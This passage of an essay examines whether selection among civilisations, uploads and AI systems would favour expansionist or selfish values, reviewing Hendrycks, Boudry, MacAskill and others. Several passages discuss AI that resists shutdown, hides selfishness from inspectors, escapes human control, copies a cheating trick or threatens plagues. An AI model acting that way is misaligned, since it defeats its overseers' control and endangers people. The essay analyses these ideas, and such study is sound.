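Even agents who judge actions only by their results might object to a winning strategy. The most competitive way to run a society might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a loss and its rival ignores. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal economies and free governments, which reassures many people, is evidence from about a hundred years and very few of the possible political systems. A good agent could still copy a harmful strategy if it expected to do enough good later. One of Shulman's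 readers worried that every lost probe that ran out of energy might feel as though it were starving. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for a mind, so even very unhappy ones would not change total welfare much.

Good agents may also have people to protect. Christiano notes that an AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that humans need, and humans could not make the same threat back. Humans could make themselves safer by going into storage until the danger had passed, although most would hate to do so. He adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they could instead be more vulnerable than humans.

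Agents that do not care what their successors want can keep whatever resources others use to prevent value drift, the unintended change of values over time. Christiano thinks such drift is the most obvious way copying has failed historically. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make later generations carry them out. But Christiano is not very troubled by this kind of drift, partly because later generations may be wiser. A nobleman who mainly hoped that they would decide well for themselves had less to lose from it.

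Persuasion may favour some values over others. If simple ideologies spread more easily than complicated ones, a movement to make the universe as complex as possible could win converts with methods that would not work for subtler ideals. Christiano also notes that someone who wants to redirect an AI that does "whatever Paul wants" can change Paul's mind instead of attacking him. Shulman's probes would have the same weakness if they waited for orders, since a rival who could forge the orders would not need to fight.

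Finally, agents who think less may act sooner. Carlsmith describes an agent that never thinks about the great suffering its strategy causes, though it would regret it if it did. A reader of his talk added that a race to launch probes would penalise anyone who stopped to reflect. If a civilisation deliberated for a thousand years while a neighbour ten light-years away launched ships at once, the ships would arrive long before it had finished. Probes that can receive orders later solve much of this problem, because their owners can deliberate during the flight. Such probes do not help people who still need to decide whether launching is a good idea.

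An audience member asked Carlsmith whether these failures really favour bad values, since bad agents can also have scruples or weak points. He conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose any rival from all possible value systems, and some imaginable values would almost certainly have an edge over one's own. He had defined the locust as wanting what everyone else hopes to avoid. He took this as a reason for hope, because real competition may never produce such a rival.

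The hope is weaker if competition itself creates locusts. Another questioner suggested that real rivals would be only partly locust-like, and Carlsmith replied that selection would still favor the more locust-like ones. Agents often start by wanting growth as a means to something else. Those that come to want it for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and selection could then push their successors further toward valuing growth for itself.

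A reader of the transcript traced part of the disagreement to two uses of the word "values". It can mean the habits by which something survives and spreads, like an animal's instincts or a traditional society's customs, or it can mean goals unrelated to survival, like those of a utilitarian or a paperclip maximiser. An agent with values of the second kind can adopt any strategy and remain the same agent. But a community that values its sabbath cannot work seven days a week until the competition ends without giving up what it values. Shulman's argument is therefore persuasive for utilitarians, who can postpone everything they care about, but much less so for people whose idea of a good life includes how they treat others in the meantime.

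### Selection within and between civilisations

Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, states premise 2 in its most general form. Some values favour expansion more than others, so other things being equal, the civilisations that control the most resources should tend to hold values that favour expansion. An agent that loves spreading will probably spread further than one that hates polluting space. Buhler calls the thesis trivially true and says the real uncertainty is how strong the effect is.

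Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation, which favours the members best at surviving, multiplying and expanding, from selection between civilisations, which gives more territory to those that end up with the most expansionist values. He expects selection within civilisations to be far stronger, because it has more room to act, unless it is stopped by an early value lock-in, after which the values of whoever controls resources no longer change. If lock-in came before expansionist values had time to spread, only selection between civilisations would remain.

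Another reason to agree with him is that small differences in speed matter less between civilisations that start far apart. Factions within one civilisation start next to each other, so a slightly faster one can surround the other. If two civilisations begin a billion light-years apart, a 1% advantage in speed wouldn't let either surround the other before the reachable universe runs out. The slower one would mainly lose territory along the border. A reader of Buhler's post made the related point that if ships can fly at almost the speed of light, a slightly expansionist civilisation spreads nearly as fast as a fanatical one.

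Buhler gives two reasons why selection within a civilisation might be stronger than it looks. Advanced AI could make it much faster, and people living in Hanson's "dream time" may underrate the pressure because they have rarely felt it. He also presents a counterargument, the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", which is a general version of Shulman's. Agents with very different aims could all settle space first to avoid falling behind and pursue their real aims afterwards, which would leave selection little to act on. He thinks Shulman's version can be challenged, but accepts that it narrows the gap between many value systems.

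One commenter judged selection between civilisations "extremely weak" and selection within them "fairly weak". Strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, and the commenter said the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed only somewhat more grasping than average. Buhler replied that the race that matters has not started yet. He imagined two groups of settlers, one that cares only about grabbing territory and one that wants to do it safely. If they compete separately, the reckless group wins. If the cautious settlers join the reckless ones to restrain them, they slow the project down, and the reckless settlers push them out or wear them down until they stop objecting.

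Both outcomes depend on caution slowing a group down. That is plausible for a single launch, but a reckless group that lost most of its ships to avoidable accidents would not stay ahead for long. Buhler's story also assumes that neither group can make the other accept a compromise before the race begins.

Another commenter asked how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, a civilisation that refuses one can choose another. If the only route involves creating programs that suffer, civilisations that refuse to create them will lose to those that don't mind, or to those that mind but do it anyway to compete. Nobody knows which is the case. The second possibility would be a serious problem for Shulman's argument, because copying the winning strategy would mean causing the suffering.

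Another comment suggested that AI could undo much of the selection that had already happened. If many civilisations lose control to machines with values nobody intended, those values may be closer to random than to what evolution or culture favoured, and selection would have to start again with the machines.

### Who decides what the settlers are like

A small number of people may determine which values enter the race. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché, 2025) reviews the filters that determine who these people are. It calls them the shapers of a space-faring civilisation, and defines them as the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power of the traits of everyone in the civilisation that produced it. Riché guesses that on Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or ten thousand people if power is less concentrated.

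Riché describes a series of contests in which the winners take most of the prize. Some kinds of chemistry and planet produce intelligent life sooner than others. The first species able to build a technological civilisation probably dominates its planet. Within that species, regions with good farmland and trade routes have an advantage, then the countries and companies that innovate fastest, and finally the individuals who influence the first superintelligent AI. He expects these individuals to be very able, good at working in teams, and probably keen on power or status.

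Other filters remove whole civilisations. Those that cooperate badly, or have little sympathy for the victims of war, are more likely to destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they can settle other stars. Civilisations that grow slowly have more time to destroy themselves. Such filters favour at least some decent traits, which a contest between companies may not.

Riché concludes that the shapers of different civilisations may be more alike than people usually assume. He defers the arguments against this view. The evidence for the later contests comes from a single planet, and much of it from the present-day technology industry. The early contests also constrain bodies more than values, since two species could share a chemistry and a climate and still want different things. If he is right, selection between civilisations would have little variation to act on, but the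 settlers from all of them might still take their first instructions from people unusually fond of power.

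## Whether designed minds would evolve at all

Once the first settlers have their instructions, selection can change what later settlers are like only if they differ in their values and pass those differences on (premise 1). Animals meet this condition because they reproduce with errors and mix their genes. Designed minds might not, since engineers could make every copy identical to the original.

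### Copying without errors

Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation could almost eliminate accidental mutation. Uploads could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Error-correcting codes, which store extra information so that a computer can repair damage, would catch most other faults. He also cites a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to encrypt the instructions inside self-copying machines, so that any random change turns them into gibberish. A mutant machine would then almost certainly not work at all, let alone be slightly fitter than its parent.

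Such checks can be extremely reliable. Suppose each mind's file has a 256-bit fingerprint, a number calculated from the whole file. A randomly damaged file has about a one in 10^77 chance of matching it. If a civilisation made 10^50 copies and all of them were damaged, the chance that even one would pass the check would be about one in 10^27. Human DNA, by comparison, picks up about one error per hundred million letters each generation, which gives every child dozens of new mutations.

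But fingerprints only detect accidental copying errors. Someone who edits a mind on purpose can calculate a new fingerprint for the edited version, and a mind can also change after it starts running.

### How much selection would be left

The technologist Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity, arguing that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied that the useful question is how much pressure there would be. In the Price equation, selection changes a trait by its covariance with fitness, and this covariance is tiny if the trait hardly varies, even if it predicts fitness perfectly.

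The population from the earlier example shows how quickly the effect shrinks. Half its members spent 10% of their income on good lives and half spent nothing, and each extra percentage point lowered fitness by 0.02. In the table, each point still lowers fitness by 0.02, but the gap in spending between the two halves narrows.

| Spending of the two halves | Fall in the average after one generation | Lowest average possible without new variants |
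|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 0.5 points | 0% |
| 4% and 6% | 0.02 points | 4% |
| 4.9% and 5.1% | 0.0002 points | 4.9% |

The gap in the last row is 50 times narrower than in the first, and the response to selection is 2,500 times smaller.

Poor inheritance also limits selection. Suppose each child keeps only half of its parent's departure from a standard design that spends 5%, and that enough new differences arise to keep selection as strong as in the first row. Average spending falls by a quarter of a percentage point in the first generation but never drops below 4.5%, because old changes eventually fade as fast as new ones arrive. With perfect inheritance, the average would reach zero in ten generations.

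Yudkowsky thinks companies don't copy themselves accurately enough for natural selection to make them complex. A company's character depends largely on a few people, who cannot be copied when it founds another company. DNA is copied accurately enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, after which a second gene that depends on it can spread too. Complex organs arise in this way. Companies have complex procedures mainly because people designed them, and bankruptcy only removes some of the worst designs.

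His other example is a self-copying machine with encrypted instructions. Some errors could still get through. For example, a robot arm that fails to attach one carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault. Suppose this fault lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. One machine would need 266 doublings, or about three days, to produce as many machines as there are atoms in the observable universe. In that time, the number of faulty machines would rise relative to the others by about two parts in a million.

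Growth would have to stop well before then, and selection would almost stop too unless many machines kept dying and being replaced. Yudkowsky suggests that diamond machines might last so long that, after they had consumed the Earth, less than one generation would pass before the Sun died.

This is a good answer to Metzger, but it works only if the advantage is tiny and there are very few generations. At Hanson's frontier, a lineage might go through 10,000 generations while crossing the galaxy. An inherited advantage of 0.1% per generation would then increase its numbers about 22,000-fold relative to its rivals.

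### Sorting the values that already exist

Yudkowsky was asking when selection could build complex adaptations, which takes a long series of new variants. Selection can also change existing variants' shares of the population, which requires no new mutations. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this sorting alone can have dramatic results. Hanson's fastest colonists could be very rare at the start and still dominate the frontier later, without becoming more complex.

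Bostrom thinks any plan that relies on preventing mutations would fail. He assumes that at least some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and happily give up leisure to increase their numbers. Perfect copying would preserve their preferences too, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

Sorting alone can't produce anyone more expansionist than the most expansionist founder. Picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 yes-or-no choices, far too few to specify anything as complex as an eye. But engineers would supply complex new minds, as managers supply companies with new procedures, and competition would only have to sort them. If engineers based each set of designs on the previous winners, changes could accumulate without copying errors.

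How much effect sorting could have therefore depends on who the founders are and whether anyone adds new designs. The settlers would resemble the last row of the table if they all ran the same carefully checked program, and would be closer to the first row if anyone who could afford a probe could launch one.

### How identical copies could come to differ

Even settlers who started with the same program might not stay the same. Bostrom's uploads hire and share mental modules, and a new combination of modules could behave in ways nobody predicted from the parts. Adding a new ability to a mind could have similar effects. An individual might also develop a taste for unlimited expansion as it matured, or pick one up from a new idea. Bostrom thinks reliably preventing these changes might require a completely static society that banned experiments and enhancement, which he considers undesirable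 in itself.

Selection could act on whole combinations of modules only if the combinations were inherited. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey makes this point about partnerships between people and AI, which would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. A team that formed for one job and then broke up would leave selection little to act on, although its members might remember what had worked.

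Bostrom suggests that agents could protect themselves with safety pacts. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could copy itself and let the copy reverse the change if the copy disapproved of the result. This should catch sudden changes but may miss slow ones, because each overseer would have slightly different values from the one before and might approve one more small step.

Even very rare changes add up over enough generations if they mostly go one way. Suppose one in a million eudaemonic agents has a successor that cares only about multiplying, and that the lineages of these successors never change back. After a million generations, only 37% of lineages would still have eudaemonic values, even if losing those values gave them no advantage. If it did, far fewer would.

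Agents might also pick up behaviour from one another. If one member of a team finds a way to get a good score by cheating, and its teammates see the trick work and copy it, the habit could spread through the whole team, even if every member started from the same file.

This would be transmission of behaviour, not selection by fitness, because the cheats would not have left more copies of themselves than the honest agents. In the Price equation, it belongs in the transmission term. The change would contribute to selection if people or other AI systems then copied the cheats more often. Either way, initially identical agents could come to behave differently after different experiences, so checking the original files would not be enough to keep a population uniform.

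### Selection by breeders and selection in the wild

Today's AI systems already seem to meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Hendrycks argues that they can inherit features without copying themselves, because a company that trains a model from scratch still reuses designs, data and training methods that worked before. He also expects AI systems to vary widely because their users want different things, and cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation.

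Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one system that is easy to switch off and another that people have built into their daily operations, so that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first more often, so systems like the second will accumulate even if nobody wants them to. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told never to break it, so companies that give the looser order may do better than their rivals.

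In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore distinguish blind selection from domestication, in which people control reproduction. Domestication produces whatever traits the breeders want, so a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for killing, as some people breed dogs for fighting.

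They also argue that AI development is only loosely Darwinian. Engineers partly understand what they are doing and can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. This makes it harder to say which lineage of AI is winning, but a feature that every company copies because it attracts customers is still spreading by selection.

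Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reply that the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. They point out that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess computers now play far better than any human and are no harder to control. The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while the systems that worry Müller and colleagues could act in the world.

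Müller and colleagues also argue that no single breeder is in control. Anyone can copy and modify a freely available AI model. A company might select for docility, but the platforms that use its models might then select for holding people's attention, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry responds that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every AI will turn out the same. Even an AI that criminals bred for attack would have traits that some human wanted.

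This is a good reply to the claim that AI must become selfish, but it barely covers competition among the breeders. A company that prefers gentle AI may lose its customers to one that breeds whatever makes the most money. People would still approve every copy, but those who approved the most competitive systems would keep that power. Control over reproduction stops selection for ruthlessness only if breeders can reject a ruthless system without losing out to competitors who accept it.

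Another objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to do this, so hiding does not explain where selfishness comes from. They are right about the origin, but selection needs only a few selfish systems to start with, and faulty training could produce those. If inspectors caught only the systems that hid their selfishness badly, the other selfish systems would still be there to be copied.

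Müller and colleagues describe a similar problem with containing AI that evolves in the wild. Antibiotics that fail to kill all the bacteria leave the most resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would favour the systems best at escaping control. Boudry agrees that AI which "goes feral" and copies itself without supervision would be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than permanent victory for either side. His opponents are less hopeful. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans. According to the release, such AI could inherit what its predecessors had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

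Two systems show the difference between evolution with and without a breeder. In Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites that lived off those parasites, although nobody had chosen these traits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests it on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to have offspring, and the agents also get better at modifying code, including their own. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to open evolution. Boudry disagrees, because people still choose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

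A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs are not wolves. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans bred their ancestors. AI that escaped human control might also keep many of the traits its designers gave it. This suggests that good design could delay the effects of selection, though the delay might be short for minds that copy themselves every day.

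### Value lock-in

Designers who worried about such changes might try to fix values permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave it. Their values can still change within that set.

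The philosopher William MacAskill summarises how this could work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. A dominant power writes a constitution and builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. The AGI may change as it learns, so from time to time the power reloads the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

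Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and that it can defend itself. If it kept everyone from acting on other values, selection would have no variation to act on.

MacAskill describes several other routes. Rulers might live forever, or copy themselves. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Parents and governments might design the next generation to share their values, so that a dictator would not need to watch the population for signs of revolt. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer, for example, might remove their own ability to doubt.

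Lock-in might not require a permanent solution at the start. In MacAskill's example, which he calls lock-in escape velocity, a world government that can stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on. This works only if the risk of failure keeps falling from one stage to the next. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage would have only about a one in three chance of surviving the first ten stages, which would take a little over 10,000 years.

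Regimes have fallen because rulers died or made mistakes, because of rebellions, invasions and natural disasters, or because new technology upset the balance of power. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove or greatly reduce most of these threats. Outsiders could still overthrow a locked-in regime if attackers had the advantage in war. A dictator might also choose to give up power, though MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely to reconsider their values because nobody can make them face an opposing argument.

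The AGI's original version could confirm that a successor had the same goals, but a less obvious problem is that the constitution might not cover kinds of mind that nobody had imagined when it was written. Branches of a civilisation millions of light-years apart might then interpret it differently, and natural selection could again act on the differences.

Selection can continue after lock-in if several groups lock in different values. Each group then passes on its values perfectly, as in the original two-lineage example, and the fastest-growing group still takes over. Sorting would work better than it does without lock-in, because no group could copy its rivals' values or drift towards them. Selection would end only if there were no territory left to claim and the groups stopped gaining it from one another. MacAskill thinks this could happen if star systems are easy to defend, because whoever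 settled them first could then keep them indefinitely.

Selection would also have little time to act if one group sent probes directly to every reachable galaxy, as Sandberg and Armstrong described, and locked in the probes' values. Most of the selection would already have happened at home, among the people and AI systems competing to decide what the probes carried.

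## Whether the survivors would cooperate and care about others

Whoever wins the competition to decide what the probes carry will probably need allies. Premise 4 is that the things people value use up resources and are not needed for success. Cooperation may be an exception, because a group whose members help one another can often do what selfish individuals cannot.

### When helping pays

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as an individual that gives up some of its own fitness to benefit another. A defector gives up nothing and helps nobody. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and no other mechanism favors cooperation, defectors receive as much help as cooperators without giving up any fitness, so they multiply faster until no cooperators remain. Average fitness falls as this happens, because it is highest in a population of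 only cooperators and lowest in a population of only defectors.

Nowak describes five mechanisms through which natural selection can lead to cooperation. The last column of the table shows what each requires if helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3.

| Mechanism | Why helping can pay | Condition | With c = 1 and b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives may carry the same genes | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
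| Direct reciprocity | The recipient may return the favour | w > c/b | More than a 1/3 chance of meeting again |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others reward a good reputation | q > c/b | More than a 1/3 chance of knowing someone's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters | b/c > k | Fewer than 3 neighbours each, on average |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | Maximum group size (n) less than twice the number of groups (m) |

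The condition for kin selection is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the copies of his genes saved would, on average, equal those lost.

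Two copies of the same upload are identical, so their relatedness is 1. If their main competitors are other lineages, selection favours any sacrifice that helps the other copy more than it harms the one making it. Copies in such a lineage could therefore be as unselfish towards each other as the sterile workers in an ant colony, without ever helping an outsider.

Direct reciprocity does not require relatedness, only a high enough chance, w, that the same two individuals will meet again. Suppose two cooperators each gain 2 per meeting, while a defector gains 3 from its first meeting with a cooperator and nothing afterwards, because the cooperator stops helping. If w is 1/2, a pair can expect two meetings, so two cooperators gain 4 each and cooperation does better than defection. If w is only 1/5, the pair can expect 1.25 meetings, so two cooperators gain 2.5 each and defection does better.

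### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs that people had submitted played this kind of game. The first had 14 entries, and the second had 63. Every program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random. In each round, two programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

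The program tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Axelrod thought it did well because it was never the first to defect, retaliated when its opponent defected, and forgave an opponent that went back to cooperating.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, but the other entries favoured it. Entrants knew the results of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in three-quarters of their moves. When every move had a 1% chance of flipping by accident, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. One accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Nowak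 describes a more generous version that still cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where the helper loses c and the recipient gains b. If c is 1 and b is 3, that probability is two-thirds.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 strategies. Eight of the top ten were strategies that computers had bred or trained for the game. They cooperated strongly with one another but much less with weaker opponents, and seemed to succeed partly by exploiting those opponents. The best program from Axelrod's tournament, which was not tit-for-tat, came 16th.

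The survivors of a long competition would probably resemble the bred strategies more than the programs that people sent to Axelrod. However, a tournament differs from natural selection because the weak programs stay in it to the end. In a real population, exploiters would gradually run out of victims and then have to live on what they could gain from one another. That would favour cooperation among the strong, but only after the weak had died out.

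### Those who cannot repay

Under these mechanisms, selection mostly favours helping relatives, partners, and anyone who could retaliate. In direct reciprocity, someone who can never return a favour or punish an injury is equivalent to someone the helper will never meet again, so w is effectively zero and selection does not favour helping them, however large the benefit. Farm animals, conquered people without weapons, and any program that its owner can delete are all in this position.

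Group selection can leave outsiders worse off than indifference would. In Nowak's model, whenever a successful group splits in two, another group dies out, so helping spreads because it makes a group better at replacing its neighbours. Helping spreads easily when there are many small groups. With a million colonies of at most a thousand members each, the recipient needs to gain only about a tenth of a percent more than the helper loses, assuming that selection is weak and groups rarely split. Hanson's guess that frontier colonies might band together to keep outsiders away fits this pattern.

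Indirect reciprocity is a partial exception, because the reward for helping comes from people other than the recipient. Nowak uses it to explain why people give to charities that will never give anything back, and thinks it led to the evolution of morality. Someone could earn a good reputation by looking after the helpless, if others admire this.

The survivors might not cooperate or care about others. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) modelled the evolution of the rules by which people judge one another. Under the rule that emerged, people gain a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing to help someone with a bad one, and they gain a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Anyone who helps an outcast therefore loses both what they give and their good reputation. The same mechanism could support a society that honours people for protecting animals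 or one that despises them for it.

Distance is a further obstacle to cooperation. The science writer Keith Cooper, in an exchange on the website Centauri Dreams, argues that neither kin selection nor reciprocity fits contact between civilizations at different stars, because aliens would not be our relatives and a reply to a message might take thousands of years, if it came at all.

This objection is strong for creatures with human lifespans but weaker for long-lived ones. Suppose two civilisations are 500 light-years apart, so each exchange takes 1,000 years. If there is a 0.01% chance each year that one of them will disappear, the chance of another exchange is about 90%, far above the one-third that the example requires. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the chance of another exchange drops to about 14% and cooperation fails. Reciprocity over such distances requires patient and stable partners,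 and even then it covers only those who have something to offer.

### Human concern for strangers and animals

People help those who cannot repay them. They send money to strangers on other continents and pass laws against cruelty to animals. Such help could be a counterexample to the theory, a by-product of the mechanisms it describes, or a luxury that will not last.

A reader of one of Buhler's posts offered humans as a counterexample, arguing that they are both the most moral species and the dominant one, and that in 10,000 years they have gone from caring about kin and tribe to cooperating across nations and trading across the world. If wider cooperation makes societies stronger, selection may favour it. Another reader replied that people now treat farm animals with a cruelty few earlier cultures matched. The first reader conceded that industrial civilisation had probably done more harm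 than good if animals count, and explained moral progress as the growth of reciprocity, often backed by punishment. That explanation fits the record well, but it undermines the counterexample, because the people who gained most could usually work, trade, vote or fight, and farm animals cannot trade, vote or fight.

Sympathy for strangers may be a by-product of how our ancestors lived. In a small band, nearly everyone a person could help was a relative, a future partner or someone who would hear about it. A general tendency to feel sympathy would have worked well enough without a calculation each time, and people still feel it for a stranger in a photograph or an injured dog. Bostrom explains the modern desire for sex without children in the same way. Sympathy of this kind might survive further selection if it could not be separated from the trustworthiness that makes someone a good partner.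 The two may be inseparable in human brains, but engineers who could edit minds might find a way to keep the trustworthiness and remove the sympathy.

Hanson's "dream time" supports the luxury reading, since he argues that humans evolved to spend more on charity and morals in times of plenty. Buhler's readers gave examples: machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, and household appliances and lower child mortality gave women time for paid work and university. If concern for others grew because people could afford it, it could shrink again at subsistence incomes. But the same wealth paid for factory farms, so wealth does not reliably make people care more about others.

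The by-product reading seems the most likely explanation of where this concern came from, and the luxury reading helps explain how far it now extends. Neither implies that the concern will soon vanish. If it uses about a hundredth of a lineage's income, as good lives did in the original two-lineage example, a rival without it might need more than 100,000 years to take over.

### Whether aggressive civilisations destroy themselves

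A more optimistic argument is that selection removes violent civilisations before they can reach the stars. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made it in 1983, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. They argued that civilisations devoted to territory and violence do not last long once they have apocalyptic weapons, and that those that survive have already learned to live with other groups in mutual respect. On this view, the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are the least likely to conquer it. Papagiannis reached a similar conclusion from the limits of growth.

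The idea remains popular among people who search for alien signals. According to HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI*, the astronomer Jill Tarter used it to answer Stephen Hawking's warning that contact could be disastrous. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) points out that the idea can also explain why we detect no signals, since life could be common and still go undetected if most civilisations destroy themselves.

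The argument describes a real selection effect, but even if most aggressive civilisations are eliminated, the survivors among them could still take most of the galaxy. Suppose that 50 of 100 civilisations are peaceful and 50 aggressive, and that 90% of the peaceful ones survive the invention of such weapons but only 10% of the aggressive ones do. That leaves 45 peaceful civilisations and five aggressive ones. If each aggressive civilisation then settles a hundred times as much territory as each peaceful one, the five will hold 92% of the settled territory.

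Sagan and Newman wanted a much stricter filter than that, writing that the adaptation to peace must apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". Their reason was probably that tiny individual risks add up. If ten billion people each had a one in a trillion chance per year of using a weapon that could end civilisation, the total risk would be 1% a year, and civilisation would have about a one in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

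The same uniformity would have to continue after settlement began. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) argues that a civilisation that had filled its galaxy and could build self-replicating ships with few resources would spread to other galaxies if there were even the mildest preference for further expansion in any one of its 10^11 solar systems. If each system had a one in a billion chance of departing from a shared decision not to expand, about a hundred would. Sagan and Newman also suggested that advanced civilisations might avoid unconstrained self-replicating probes because the probes could infect the galaxy, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts. That restraint would have to be just as widespread.

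Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes another of their reasons to expect little expansion. In a society of immortals, space travel would be more dangerous than staying at home, so selection would remove anyone who lacked a passion for long life. The result would be a civilisation committed to stasis. But the argument assumes "no initial differential replication", meaning that nobody starts out reproducing faster than anyone else, whereas Hanson's frontier settlers do reproduce at different rates.

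The filter may also work for only a short time. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a civilisation is in danger only while it can destroy itself and all its colonies. One self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate the Earth after a disaster. If an aggressive species had a 1% risk of destroying itself each year and needed 200 years to found such a colony, about 13% of such species would survive long enough to do so.

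### Peace at home and ruthlessness abroad

Even a perfect filter against self-destruction would not necessarily select for kindness. Brin (2010), in *The Other Kind of Aliens*, thinks a species is more likely to end its wars through a stable and thoroughly repressive oligarchy than by becoming pacifist. Such a society could be peaceful inside, as Ming China was, and still attack anything outside that it disliked. Cooper similarly imagines a species at peace with itself but xenophobic, and a planet that a dictatorship keeps quiet. Surveillance could provide the uniformity that Sagan and Newman's argument requires, even if individuals did not respect one another.

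Brin quotes Hanson's observation that many species on Earth have lasted for millions of years and remained aggressive. This misses part of the argument, since none of those species had nuclear weapons. Hanson argues more convincingly that even mildly hostile aliens might exterminate humanity if they thought it could become a threat, and might regard this as self-defence.

Selection among civilisations might also favour traits that have nothing to do with ethics. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection tends to eliminate species that advertise their existence. The survivors would then be discreet, but they could be either gentle or predatory, and we could not tell which from the absence of signals.

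In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) revives the optimistic argument without relying on self-destruction. In this argument, a civilisation that starts to settle other stars soon loses control of its colonies, which may become stronger than it. Its best protection is a network of neighbours who defend one another. Members need not keep weapons ready, because they can build them once an attacker appears. Borisenko concludes that benevolent civilisations will dominate and hostile ones will be rare.

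This is reciprocity on a large scale, and it could work if attacks are slow enough for allies to respond. It would also give aggressors a reason not to attack. But it protects only members and possible members. One reason Borisenko gives for a benevolent network to expand is to leave fewer empty planets nearby where hostile civilisations might evolve. Settling those planets would also stop peaceful species from evolving there, and species that do not yet exist cannot join an alliance or object to the settlement.

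### Whether concern about suffering is a handicap

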